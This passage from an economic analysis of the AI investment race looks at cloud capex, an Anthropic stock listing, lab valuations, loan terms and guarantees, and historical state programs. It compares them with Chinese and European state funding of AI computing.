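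To tell these apart, a researcher needs an event that changes one company's spending for reasons unrelated to the demand for AI. Microsoft's late deliveries come close, but they are too small to help. A $5 billion cut reduces the combined budget of Amazon's three main rivals by about 1 percent. If b were 0.4, Amazon would cut its own spending by less than $1 billion, which is too little to detect in a forecast of "about $220 billion". The delay may also have come from a parts shortage that affected Amazon.

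Local events might work better because there are more of them. Suppose a power company delays Google's data center in one region by a year but connects another on time. A researcher could compare how much Amazon and Microsoft build in the two regions afterward, and national changes in demand or chip prices would largely cancel out. This would work best for ordinary cloud services, which customers often want nearby. But a company can train AI models almost anywhere, so its response might appear in a different region or not at all.

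Order dates would also help, because they show when a company decided to spend, while capex shows only when it was billed. The number of chips each company bought and the price it paid would show how much of an increase in spending came from higher prices and how much from additional machines. The companies publish little of this information.

The best evidence would be the cloud companies' internal budget papers. A company planning a large data center normally compares several scenarios. If the papers showed that Amazon had approved a smaller budget for the case in which Microsoft and Google built less, the difference between the two budgets would roughly measure how much of Amazon's spending was due to racing. Papers that covered only customer orders and the price of electricity would be evidence against racing, although executives don't always write down their worries about competitors.

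## What share prices, funding rounds and loan terms say investors expect

Company budgets show what AI costs but not what it is expected to earn, which investors have to estimate whenever they buy a share or make a loan. Shareholders own whatever is left after a company pays its debts, so they care how large a success might be. Lenders care mostly about whether the borrower survives, because they get the same interest however well it does. Share prices and loan terms therefore reflect different beliefs about the same company.

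### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares, which comes to $81.3 billion. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that large investors had placed orders for about $400 billion. That figure overstates demand, because investors who expect to get only a fraction of their order ask for more than they want.

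The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had raised the total to $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, about 22 percent of the money from both sales. All seven make chips or sell computing capacity, so they profit when Anthropic buys more compute. Their willingness to pay $83 a share is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic is worth than a pension fund's would be.

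At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares it has promised to employees and others as if it had already issued them. The table uses the same share count for later prices.

| | Share price ($) | Value of the company ($ trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, sale price | 83.00 | 1.50 |
| November 19, opening | 111.50 | 2.01 |
| November 19, close | 97.17 | 1.76 |
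| November 20, close | 88.91 | 1.61 |
| November 24, lowest | 75.61 | 1.37 |
| November 24, close | 81.91 | 1.48 |
| December 3, close | 121.04 | 2.19 |

The early closing prices are from Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), and those for November 24 are from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The December price is from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), which gives the company's market value as $1.58 trillion. That figure seems to leave out about 5 billion of the shares in the fully diluted count.

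Anthropic's value rose by about $820 billion between the low on November 24 and the close on December 3. Its likely profits over the coming decades can hardly have changed that much in nine days. Some of the earlier fall had little to do with Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the main US share indexes were at seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading. Nvidia's shares had their worst week since 2008. They rose nearly 30 percent when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, but Anthropic missed that rally.

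The share price also depends on trading in a small part of the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the public sale covered only about 6 percent of the fully diluted shares, and that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of those for individual investors. *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (Reuters, 2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds must buy the shares in their index at any price. One large index added Anthropic at the close on November 30, and the Nasdaq-100 will add it on December 21. Part of the recovery may therefore come from buying by index funds, or by traders trying to get in ahead of them.

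Analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive about Anthropic when its shares fell below $83, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. None of the three firms was among the banks that sold the shares, so their analysts had less reason than most to favour the company.

### Valuations since 2023

A private company's valuation is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. The table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations in billions of dollars, as the companies announced them or journalists reported them. Some of OpenAI's valuations come from sales of employees' shares, which brought the company no new money.

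| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | about 4 | about 29 |
| Early 2024 | about 18 | about 86 |
| October 2024 | – | 157 |
| March 2025 | 61.5 | 300 |
| September–October 2025 | 183 | 500 |
| February–March 2026 | 380 | 852 |
| May 2026 | 965 | – |
| November 2026 | about 1,500 | 1,250 |

In 2023 investors valued OpenAI at about seven times as much as Anthropic, but by November 2026 they valued it at less than Anthropic. Investors who bought OpenAI shares in 2023 expecting its lead to be permanent have been wrong about that so far, although they still made a great deal of money on the shares.

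Anthropic's valuation has grown more slowly than its sales. Investors paid about $37 for each dollar of annualized revenue in September 2025, $27 in February 2026, $21 in May and $19 in November. In a pure mania, one would expect this ratio to rise. However, it was back to $27 at the December 3 price.

OpenAI's latest funding round looks less favorable. Investors wired it $11 billion on November 6, Deutscher reports, and in early December it was still trying to raise the other $9 billion. The full $20 billion would cover about six months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. In a July presentation, it forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina. Two investors said OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves, so that figure may be closer to an asking price than to a market price. In the same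 month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI shares far outstripped supply.

OpenAI's valuation is 17 percent below Anthropic's at the IPO price. The two valuations are also close relative to September's annualized revenue. By Anthropic's accounting method, investors valued each dollar of revenue at $21 for Anthropic and $18 for OpenAI. By OpenAI's method, the figures are about $23 for Anthropic and $25 for OpenAI. One investor in both labs told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". That view has some merit, because Anthropic roughly breaks even while OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue.

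Private valuations also tend to be too high because investors in late rounds often have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. Suppose an investor with this right pays $20 billion for 1.6 percent of a company that is later sold for $400 billion. The investor gets $20 billion back, whereas an ordinary 1.6 percent stake would bring $6.4 billion. The reported valuation multiplies the price of the protected shares by the total number of shares, so it values ordinary shares as if they had the same protection. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, studied 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that those valuations were on average 48 percent above fair value.

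SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. The listing only partly reflects what investors think of frontier AI, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. When it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so the lab made up a fifth of the combined company's value. SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, so its shareholders own a frontier lab and depend on rent from one of that lab's competitors.

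### What $1.5 trillion requires

One way to check a valuation is to work backward from it. If shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year and receive no dividends, a company worth $1.5 trillion must be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it needs a profit of $156 billion. If it keeps 30 percent of revenue as profit, it needs about $520 billion of revenue. In general,

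revenue needed = V · (1 + r)¹⁰ / (multiple × margin),

where V is today's value and r is the return shareholders want.

Anthropic would need roughly as much revenue as Alphabet has now, about half a trillion dollars a year. Reaching that from October's annualized $81 billion would take growth of about 20 percent a year for ten years. Anthropic grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than two years of growth at that rate. But hardly any company of its size has sustained 20 percent for a decade, and Anthropic doesn't yet earn a 30 percent margin.

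The revenue needed after ten years depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows it in billions of dollars, with the margin fixed at 30 percent.

| Return shareholders want | 20 times profit | 25 times profit | 35 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 540 | 432 | 308 |
| 10% | 648 | 519 | 371 |
| 12% | 776 | 621 | 444 |
| 15% | 1,011 | 809 | 578 |

A 10 percent return is modest for a company this risky. Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) argued that investors would demand a higher return for uncertainty about Anthropic's suppliers after 2029 unless the prospectus resolved it.

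The calculation also assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares and is certain to succeed. If it issued 2 percent more shares each year to pay staff or suppliers, it would need about $630 billion of revenue. If investors think there is an even chance that the shares end up worthless, revenue in the good case has to be about $1.04 trillion.

On the other hand, the $1.5 trillion included cash. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June and has since raised about $118 billion before fees. If it had spent none of this, investors were valuing the business itself at about $1.25 trillion. But its compute commitments will use up that cash, so it is safer not to subtract it from the valuation.

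People with good information disagree widely about what Anthropic is worth. Before the listing, one shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. Assuming a 10 percent annual return and a valuation of 25 times profit in ten years, Anthropic would need about $350 billion of annual revenue by then to justify that figure, and about $760 billion to justify the December 3 share price.

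### Can all the labs be worth this much?

If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, OpenAI $1.25 trillion and xAI its February price of $250 billion, the three labs are worth $3 trillion together. On the same assumptions, they need about $1.04 trillion of revenue in ten years. These figures exclude Google DeepMind, one of the strongest competitors, because it has no price of its own.

A trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of the world's yearly output today, so customers might well spend that much if AI does a large share of office work. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive hopes its cloud business alone will take in the same amount within five to ten years. The two sums overlap, because the labs pay much of their revenue to cloud companies.

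A 30 percent profit margin is harder to believe than the revenue, because a lab with close competitors can't easily keep that much of what it earns. At a 10 percent margin, the three labs would need $3.1 trillion of revenue to justify the same valuations. All three valuations can be right only if the market is very large and competition stays weak enough for every lab to make good profits.

They can also be right if investors expect a single winner. Suppose only one of the three will survive, and the survivor is worth $3 trillion in today's money. Anthropic's price then implies a 50 percent chance of winning, OpenAI's 42 percent and xAI's 8 percent. If all three are sure to survive and split the market, each price is the value of that company's part of it. A price is an average over everything that could happen, and the average is the same in both cases. High valuations therefore can't show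 whether investors are betting on dominance or on a large shared market.

Owning shares in several labs, as the Gulf funds do, doesn't show whether an investor expects one winner or a shared market. In the one-winner case, someone who owns 1 percent of each lab ends up with $30 billion whichever lab wins, so buying all of them removes most of the risk. In the shared market, buying several is ordinary diversification. Microsoft and Nvidia now each own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though Nvidia also sells more chips when both labs spend.

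An investor who owns every competitor has a reason to dislike a race. In the earlier contest among four companies for a $2 trillion prize, someone who owned all four would want each to spend as little as possible. Yet investors with stakes in several labs have kept funding them. They may think the spending enlarges the market, or their stakes may be too small to let them stop it.

Share price reactions to news would distinguish the two cases better than price levels do. Suppose Anthropic releases a model that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. If there can be only one winner, Anthropic gains $300 billion in value and the other two together lose $300 billion. If the companies share the market, the release might raise the value of all three by showing that AI can do more than people thought. This test needs daily share prices, and OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

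Until then, the evidence is only indirect. AI stocks fell in October 2026 on the report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed. Investors seem to have treated this as bad news about AI in general. If they had mainly seen the labs as competitors for one prize, the companies that own large stakes in Anthropic should have gained. The fall is consistent with investors seeing a shared market, but also with worry that OpenAI can't pay its suppliers.

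### How share prices react to capital spending

Three of the big cloud companies reported results in the last week of October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, erasing $500 billion in market value. In after-hours trading, Amazon's fell about 7 percent and Microsoft's rose about 4 percent. These moves could reflect investors' concern about capital spending, since Alphabet's and Amazon's free cash flow was negative and Microsoft had just trimmed its budget, but they don't establish that spending was the cause.

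But share prices respond only to what investors didn't already know, and Alphabet and Amazon left their 2026 capex forecasts unchanged. Both missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, as Chittum reports, while Microsoft beat them. Google's search revenue grew 12 percent when analysts expected 15. That shortfall was about $1.7 billion for the quarter, far too little to explain a $500 billion loss in market value by itself. Investors may have decided that AI chatbots are starting to replace search. If so, they were reacting to the threat that gives Alphabet a reason to race, rather than to how much it is spending.

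The next table adds three earlier announcements, which had larger surprises about capex.

| | News about capex | Share price | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | Warned of much faster growth in 2026 | −11% | A tax charge of about $16 billion |
| Meta, January 2026 | $115–135 billion, up from $72 billion | +10% | Strong revenue forecast |
| Amazon, February 2026 | $200 billion, $50 billion above expectations | −6% | Weak profit forecast |
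| Alphabet, October 2026 | 2026 forecast unchanged | almost −13% | Missed forecasts, slower search growth |
| Amazon, October 2026 | 2026 forecast unchanged | about −7% | Missed forecasts, weak advertising |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Forecast cut by $5 billion | about +4% | Beat forecasts, fast cloud growth |

Meta gave investors similar news about capex twice in three months, and they reacted in opposite ways. In all six cases, the share price moved in line with the news that wasn't about capex.

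Amazon's announcement in February is the most interesting because it included $50 billion of spending that investors had not expected. Its shares lost about $130 billion in value, more than twice that amount. Investors may have thought that Amazon would waste the extra money and waste more in later years, or the weak profit forecast may have caused most of the fall. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 8 percent the same day, though the whole market was up.

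Economists would handle this with an event study. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and then treat the rest of its movement on the day as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b · market return).

If a share that normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market falls 7 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent, its abnormal return is −4.6 percent (with a at zero). A test of racing would compare each capex announcement with what analysts expected and measure how rivals' shares respond. Microsoft's shares should fall if investors think Amazon's extra spending will take customers from Microsoft, and rise if they think it shows strong demand for cloud computing. With four companies each making four announcements a year, a study would need several years of data to separate the effect of capex news from everything else.

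The better-known event studies concern other kinds of AI news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examined the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shares in companies whose workers did many tasks that AI could help with returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in companies whose workers did few. Investors therefore expected some of the gains from AI to go to the companies that use it, and gains those customers keep can't justify a lab's valuation.

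A rival's model can also hurt suppliers' share prices more than competitors'. On January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Alphabet fell about 4 percent and Microsoft about 2 percent, but Meta rose about 2 percent. Investors apparently thought that cheaper AI would reduce chip sales but help a company that uses AI in its own products. They were wrong about chip sales, since all four hyperscalers raised their budgets later that year.

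Share price reactions to export controls give some evidence of what investors expect from governments. In April 2025, Nvidia fell about 7 percent in a day after it disclosed that it needed a license to sell one of its chips to China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Chinese companies became subject to US export controls, their American suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 percent relative to the market, or roughly $130 billion in total. If investors had expected the government to make up for lost sales with subsidies or orders at home, the losses should have been smaller.

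### Interest rates and transformative AI

Some of the executives in this industry expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. If investors in general believed that, it should affect interest rates as well as technology shares. In a standard model,

r = ρ + γ · g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in people's consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The same is true of people who expect AI to kill them.

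Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have argued since 2023, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that long-term rates were far too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how American bond yields moved when labs released major models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, though they should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. In the study's model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely.

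So bond investors in those years don't seem to have expected what some labs say they are racing toward. Shareholders can still expect Anthropic to become as large as Alphabet, because that doesn't require the whole economy to grow faster. Interest rates were rising in November 2026. This might mean investors have changed their minds about AI, but inflation, government borrowing and company borrowing for data centers could also raise rates.

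### What lenders know that shareholders don't have to

Loan terms can distinguish the one-winner future from the shared market, even though share prices can't. In the example above, OpenAI's shares could be worth $1.25 trillion in either case. Suppose it borrows for five years, safe bonds pay 5 percent a year, and lenders to a failed lab get back 40 cents per dollar lent at the end of the loan. If OpenAI has a 42 percent chance of being the only survivor, lenders would have to charge about 20 percent a year to break even. If it has a 95 percent chance of surviving in a shared market, they could break even by charging less than 6 percent.

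Broadcom charges Anthropic 9 percent on the notes it accepts as rent. With the same assumptions about safe bonds and failed labs, a lender breaks even at that rate if the chance of failure is about 6 percent a year, or roughly one in four over five years. That risk is between what you would expect for a company that everyone thinks is safe and for one that will probably lose a winner-takes-all race. Broadcom's rate is a poor basis for this estimate because Broadcom also earns a profit on the leases and may be charging less than a bank would.

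OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive because many insurers and pension funds can buy few or no unrated bonds. It also has no widely traded bonds whose price would show how likely investors think it is to fail, so they have had to look for signs of that risk in the debts of companies that depend on OpenAI, especially Oracle.

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, soon after signing its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and in February 2026 it said it would raise $45–50 billion that year from debt and shares. The price of insuring its debt for five years rose from about 0.4 percent of the debt a year in mid-2025 to about 1.3 percent that December. The yearly chance of default implied by such a price is roughly

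price of insurance / share of the loan that lenders lose in a default.

If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, the chance of default rose from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent a year, or from 3 to about 10 percent over five years. These are upper estimates, since insurance sellers also want a profit for bearing the risk. Oracle's shares had jumped by about a third in September when it reported its new orders, which included a huge contract, but lenders soon began to worry about whether the customer could pay.

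### Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas

A company can finance a data center without showing the debt in its own accounts. Meta's 20 percent share of its data center ventures in Louisiana and Texas is $8.2 billion, and outside investors and lenders provide the other $32.8 billion. Because other investors own most of each venture, Meta doesn't report the ventures' debts as its own.

Meta set up the Louisiana venture in October 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend it. If Meta leaves early on and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays investors some of the difference. The venture paid more to borrow than Meta did on its own. It borrowed about $27 billion at roughly 2.25 percentage points more than the US government pays, while the 40-year bonds Meta sold that same month paid about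 1.1 points more than the government.

Borrowing through the venture therefore costs about $310 million a year more than if Meta had borrowed directly. In return, Meta reports less debt and gets the right to leave. A company sure it would fill the building for 20 years would have little reason to pay for that right. Meta may have cared mostly about its reported debt, but the deal at least suggests that it wanted some protection in case it built too much. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's stated willingness to risk overbuilding.

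### What the guarantees reveal

Lenders have often wanted a company other than the lab to back the financing for a data center. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI, and Google and Broadcom have given conditional support for Anthropic's capacity. If lenders charged OpenAI 12 percent on its own and 7 percent with Nvidia's guarantee, the guarantee would save $5.25 billion a year on $105 billion of debt. That saving would measure how much more lenders trust Nvidia than OpenAI, which neither company's share price shows.

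A guarantee is also evidence of what lenders expect from demand for compute in general. If a lab fails while chips are still scarce, its landlord can rent the same machines to another customer within weeks, and the lender loses little. Lenders who believed the shortage would last would not need much protection against the failure of one tenant. Those who want a guarantee seem to fear that a lab would fail just as other customers' demand fell, or that the chips would be out of date by then. Broadcom's support for the Anthropic debt covers this kind of loss in the chips' value.

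This is only moderate evidence, since any lender will take a guarantee if a rich supplier offers one. The evidence would be stronger if lenders began to finance data centers for OpenAI on the value of the machines and the lease alone, at rates close to what Microsoft or Amazon pays. That would mean that lenders, who have nothing to gain from a spectacular success, expected demand for compute to outlast any one lab.

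## What the spending would look like if states drove the race

People who call AI a contest between states have in mind races like the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The US government built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and it sent astronauts to the moon after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space. The records of both programs show what signs of state-driven spending to look for in AI.

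### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The clearest sign of a state-driven race would be that the state paid for the work and owned the results. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Taxpayers paid for both, and the government was the only customer.

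Who did the work is much less informative than who bore the financial risk. In the mid-1960s NASA had more than 34,000 employees but 375,000 contractors from companies and universities, according to *Budget of NASA*. DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant and would have borne the loss if it had failed. So companies could build and run the data centers even in a state-driven race, but if they risk their own money, that is evidence against states driving it.

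A state can also pool work that rivals would duplicate. The Manhattan Project had one bomb laboratory, at Los Alamos, but it paid for two ways of making bomb fuel because nobody knew which would work, so duplication alone is weak evidence of private competition. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their methods from each other, whereas the two fuel plants served one program under one general.

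Prices matter less to a state with a fixed goal. The Manhattan Project's planners first expected to spend about $148 million through 1944, and the government kept paying as the bill grew to almost 15 times that. If the price of chips rises by 20 percent, a government that needs a fixed number of chips spends 20 percent more. A company whose purchases fall by about 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price buys 24 percent fewer chips and spends 9 percent less. But a company afraid of losing to a rival might also pay almost any price, so insensitivity to price distinguishes a state from an ordinary buyer better than from a company in a race.

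Secrecy is strong evidence that states are driving a race, but its absence does little to rule that out. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the atomic bomb while knowing almost nothing about it. Apollo was also part of a state-driven race, yet it was broadcast on live television.

Both programs followed events abroad. President Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, and Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet flight.

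Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell quickly. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that the cost of such a project declines as the work shifts from development to production and operations. A company that reached its goal in AI would probably spend more, because a much better model would attract customers and the company would need more machines to serve them.

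Federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo may be a closer parallel to AI than the atomic bomb program, because private companies were supposed to buy the results. Oil prices had fallen sharply by 1986, and that year the government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had created to support projects too risky for industry. A state program aimed at commercial customers can therefore shrink with the market, as a company's budget would.

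### How large the 2026 spending is by comparison

Fitzgerald's estimate for the four main hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending has a midpoint of $730 billion. If US GDP is about $32 trillion this year, that is 2.3 percent of GDP, nearly six times the peak share of either Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Some of the money goes to data centers abroad and some has nothing to do with AI, so the table applies two rough guesses about how much to remove. Historical totals are in 2008 dollars.

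| | Total cost ($ billions) | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 22 | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 98 | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 0.1% |
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2026 only | 730 | 2.3% |
| The same, if 75% is for AI and 80% is in the US | 438 | 1.4% |
| The same, if 50% is for AI and 70% is in the US | 256 | 0.8% |

Even the lowest figure is twice Apollo's peak. The share would fall to 0.4 percent only if as little as about 18 percent of the capex were for AI in the United States, which is hard to believe. However, much of the money pays for chips made in Asia, while most of Apollo's was spent in the United States, so the capex adds less to the American economy than its size suggests.

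Dreier, who compiled the costs of the moon program for The Planetary Society, uses a wider count that includes the earlier Gemini flights. The total was $28.0 billion at the time. The same share of the US economy would have been $717.4 billion in 2020 and would be about $1.1 trillion in 2026. That is about as much as the four hyperscalers' combined capital spending for 2025 and 2026, including spending on things other than AI.

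Spending this large suggests that the companies expect to get their money back, because taxpayers have never paid for a peacetime technology program on this scale.

### Whose money builds Chinese AI

One would most expect to find a state-driven race in China. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that 13 large Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts US data center investment at around $800 billion, so China spends about 17 percent as much, or roughly a quarter as much relative to the size of its economy.

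Chinese state money comes in several forms that are easy to add up wrongly. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes the main funds, and Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a planned state network. The table lists these alongside the companies' own spending.

| | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
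| 13 large companies | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) | Forecast AI capex for 2026 |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) | All capex in the first half of 2026 |
| State data center network | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Draft plan for five years |
| "Big Fund" for chips, three phases | 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) | Size of the funds launched since 2014 |
| National venture capital fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Size of the fund, for several industries |
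| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Size of the fund launched in 2025 |
| All government guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Promised over two decades, for all industries |

The last figure is the least useful because it counts money that governments have promised to these funds, including money for roads and other public works, and the funds haven't received all of it. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund money went to AI-related firms. If that share applies to the $912 billion, these firms got about $20 billion a year, though "AI-related" covers much more than frontier models.

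Chinese tech companies pay for most of the country's AI data centers, and the spending is straining their finances. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba generated 22.9 billion yuan from its operations and spent 67.7 billion on capex, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). It then sold $10.2 billion of shares to pay for more capex. Tencent's capex rose 176 percent in a year to 52.8 billion yuan. ByteDance signed a $29.6 billion loan agreement, and Rhodium Group attributes more of this year's increase in spending to ByteDance than to any other company. These companies' finances look like those of the American companies on a smaller scale.

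State and private money are harder to tell apart in China than in the United States, though. Rhodium Group's 13 companies include three state-controlled telecom operators. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists the state-dominated banking system as one of four main sources of money for AI and related technology. A loan from a state bank would be evidence of a state-driven race if no commercial bank would make it, but not if it carried an ordinary interest rate.

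Local governments also compete with each other to provide land, power and subsidies. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found towns and counties winning data centers from some major cities, amid worries about overbuilding. Wang's explanation is that officials change posts every three to five years and need visible results before they move, so they prefer projects that can finish quickly and often require companies to reinvest locally. Developers proposed more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Heavy state spending can therefore produce more duplication than private competition does.

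Beijing is trying to pool the resulting computing capacity. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform that connects computing centers in 31 provincial-level regions, and the government now treats computing as basic infrastructure, like water and electricity. Under the draft plan that Bloomberg reported, the country's main planning agency would go further and link scattered data centers into one network by 2028, mostly under China Mobile and China Telecom, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the core technology.

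That plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year, almost 0.3 percent of China's GDP, which is not far below Apollo's peak share of the American economy. The state would also choose its purpose, operators and suppliers, which are other marks of a state-driven race. But the plan is a draft and partly overlaps with what the telecom companies already spend.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the whole Chinese effort is already a national project. It points to an August 2025 government plan that ties frontier AI to official targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Those targets are better evidence of what the government wants than of what it will fund. DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, has raised more than $20 billion, yet *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) quotes a leaked transcript in which its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors, "We simply can't afford to train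 the largest models available right now". Liang had reason to understate DeepSeek's resources because he was asking for money, but a government determined to win at the frontier could have covered the shortfall with a small part of its chip budget. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on frontier labs.

### What export controls do to the comparison

American export controls make it hard to learn from China what a state-driven race would look like, because they have changed both how much China spends and what it spends on. Tencent's capex gradually declined in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. When chips are scarce, low spending is weak evidence of how much a company or government wanted to spend.

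Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how tight the limit is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site's operating capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

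An effort like the Manhattan Project would probably have been more concentrated. Huawei's main AI chip at the time was the Ascend 910C, and Horinger had only about 11 percent of those sold. But even if China had gathered every 910C sold by the end of March 2026 at one site, that site would have had only about 60 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, by Cottier and Bye's figures. More spending could not quickly have closed the gap. Epoch AI, the research group that Cottier and Bye work for, estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of a crucial type of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

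Controls also raise prices, so a yuan buys less. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. Few companies can be paying that much for most of their chips. But if 60 percent of the $139 billion goes to servers at twice the American price, everything the $139 billion buys would cost about $97 billion in the United States. China's effort would then be 12 percent of the American one instead of 17.

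US chip controls probably make Chinese spending look more state-driven than it otherwise would. They make domestic chip factories more valuable, and the state funds mainly pay for those factories. US limits on investment in Chinese technology have also driven out some of the private money. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by deal value in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing set up the 60-billion-yuan AI fund. That timing fits a contest between states. It also means that part of the state's role in China is a response to American policy, and that part can't show what governments do with AI when nobody is restricting them.

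A large loosening of the controls would show whether private capex in China is limited mainly by chips, in which case it should jump when they arrive, or by money. If money was the limit, whether the government filled the gap would show how much it cared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Shipments of H200s began in August 2026, and Rhodium Group expects them to support capex in the second half of the year. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright, one of Rhodium's authors, nevertheless thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run. The loosening may not last, because in November the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers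 abroad.

### Europe's gigafactories

Europe has a motive for a state-driven race but lacks the money. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more.

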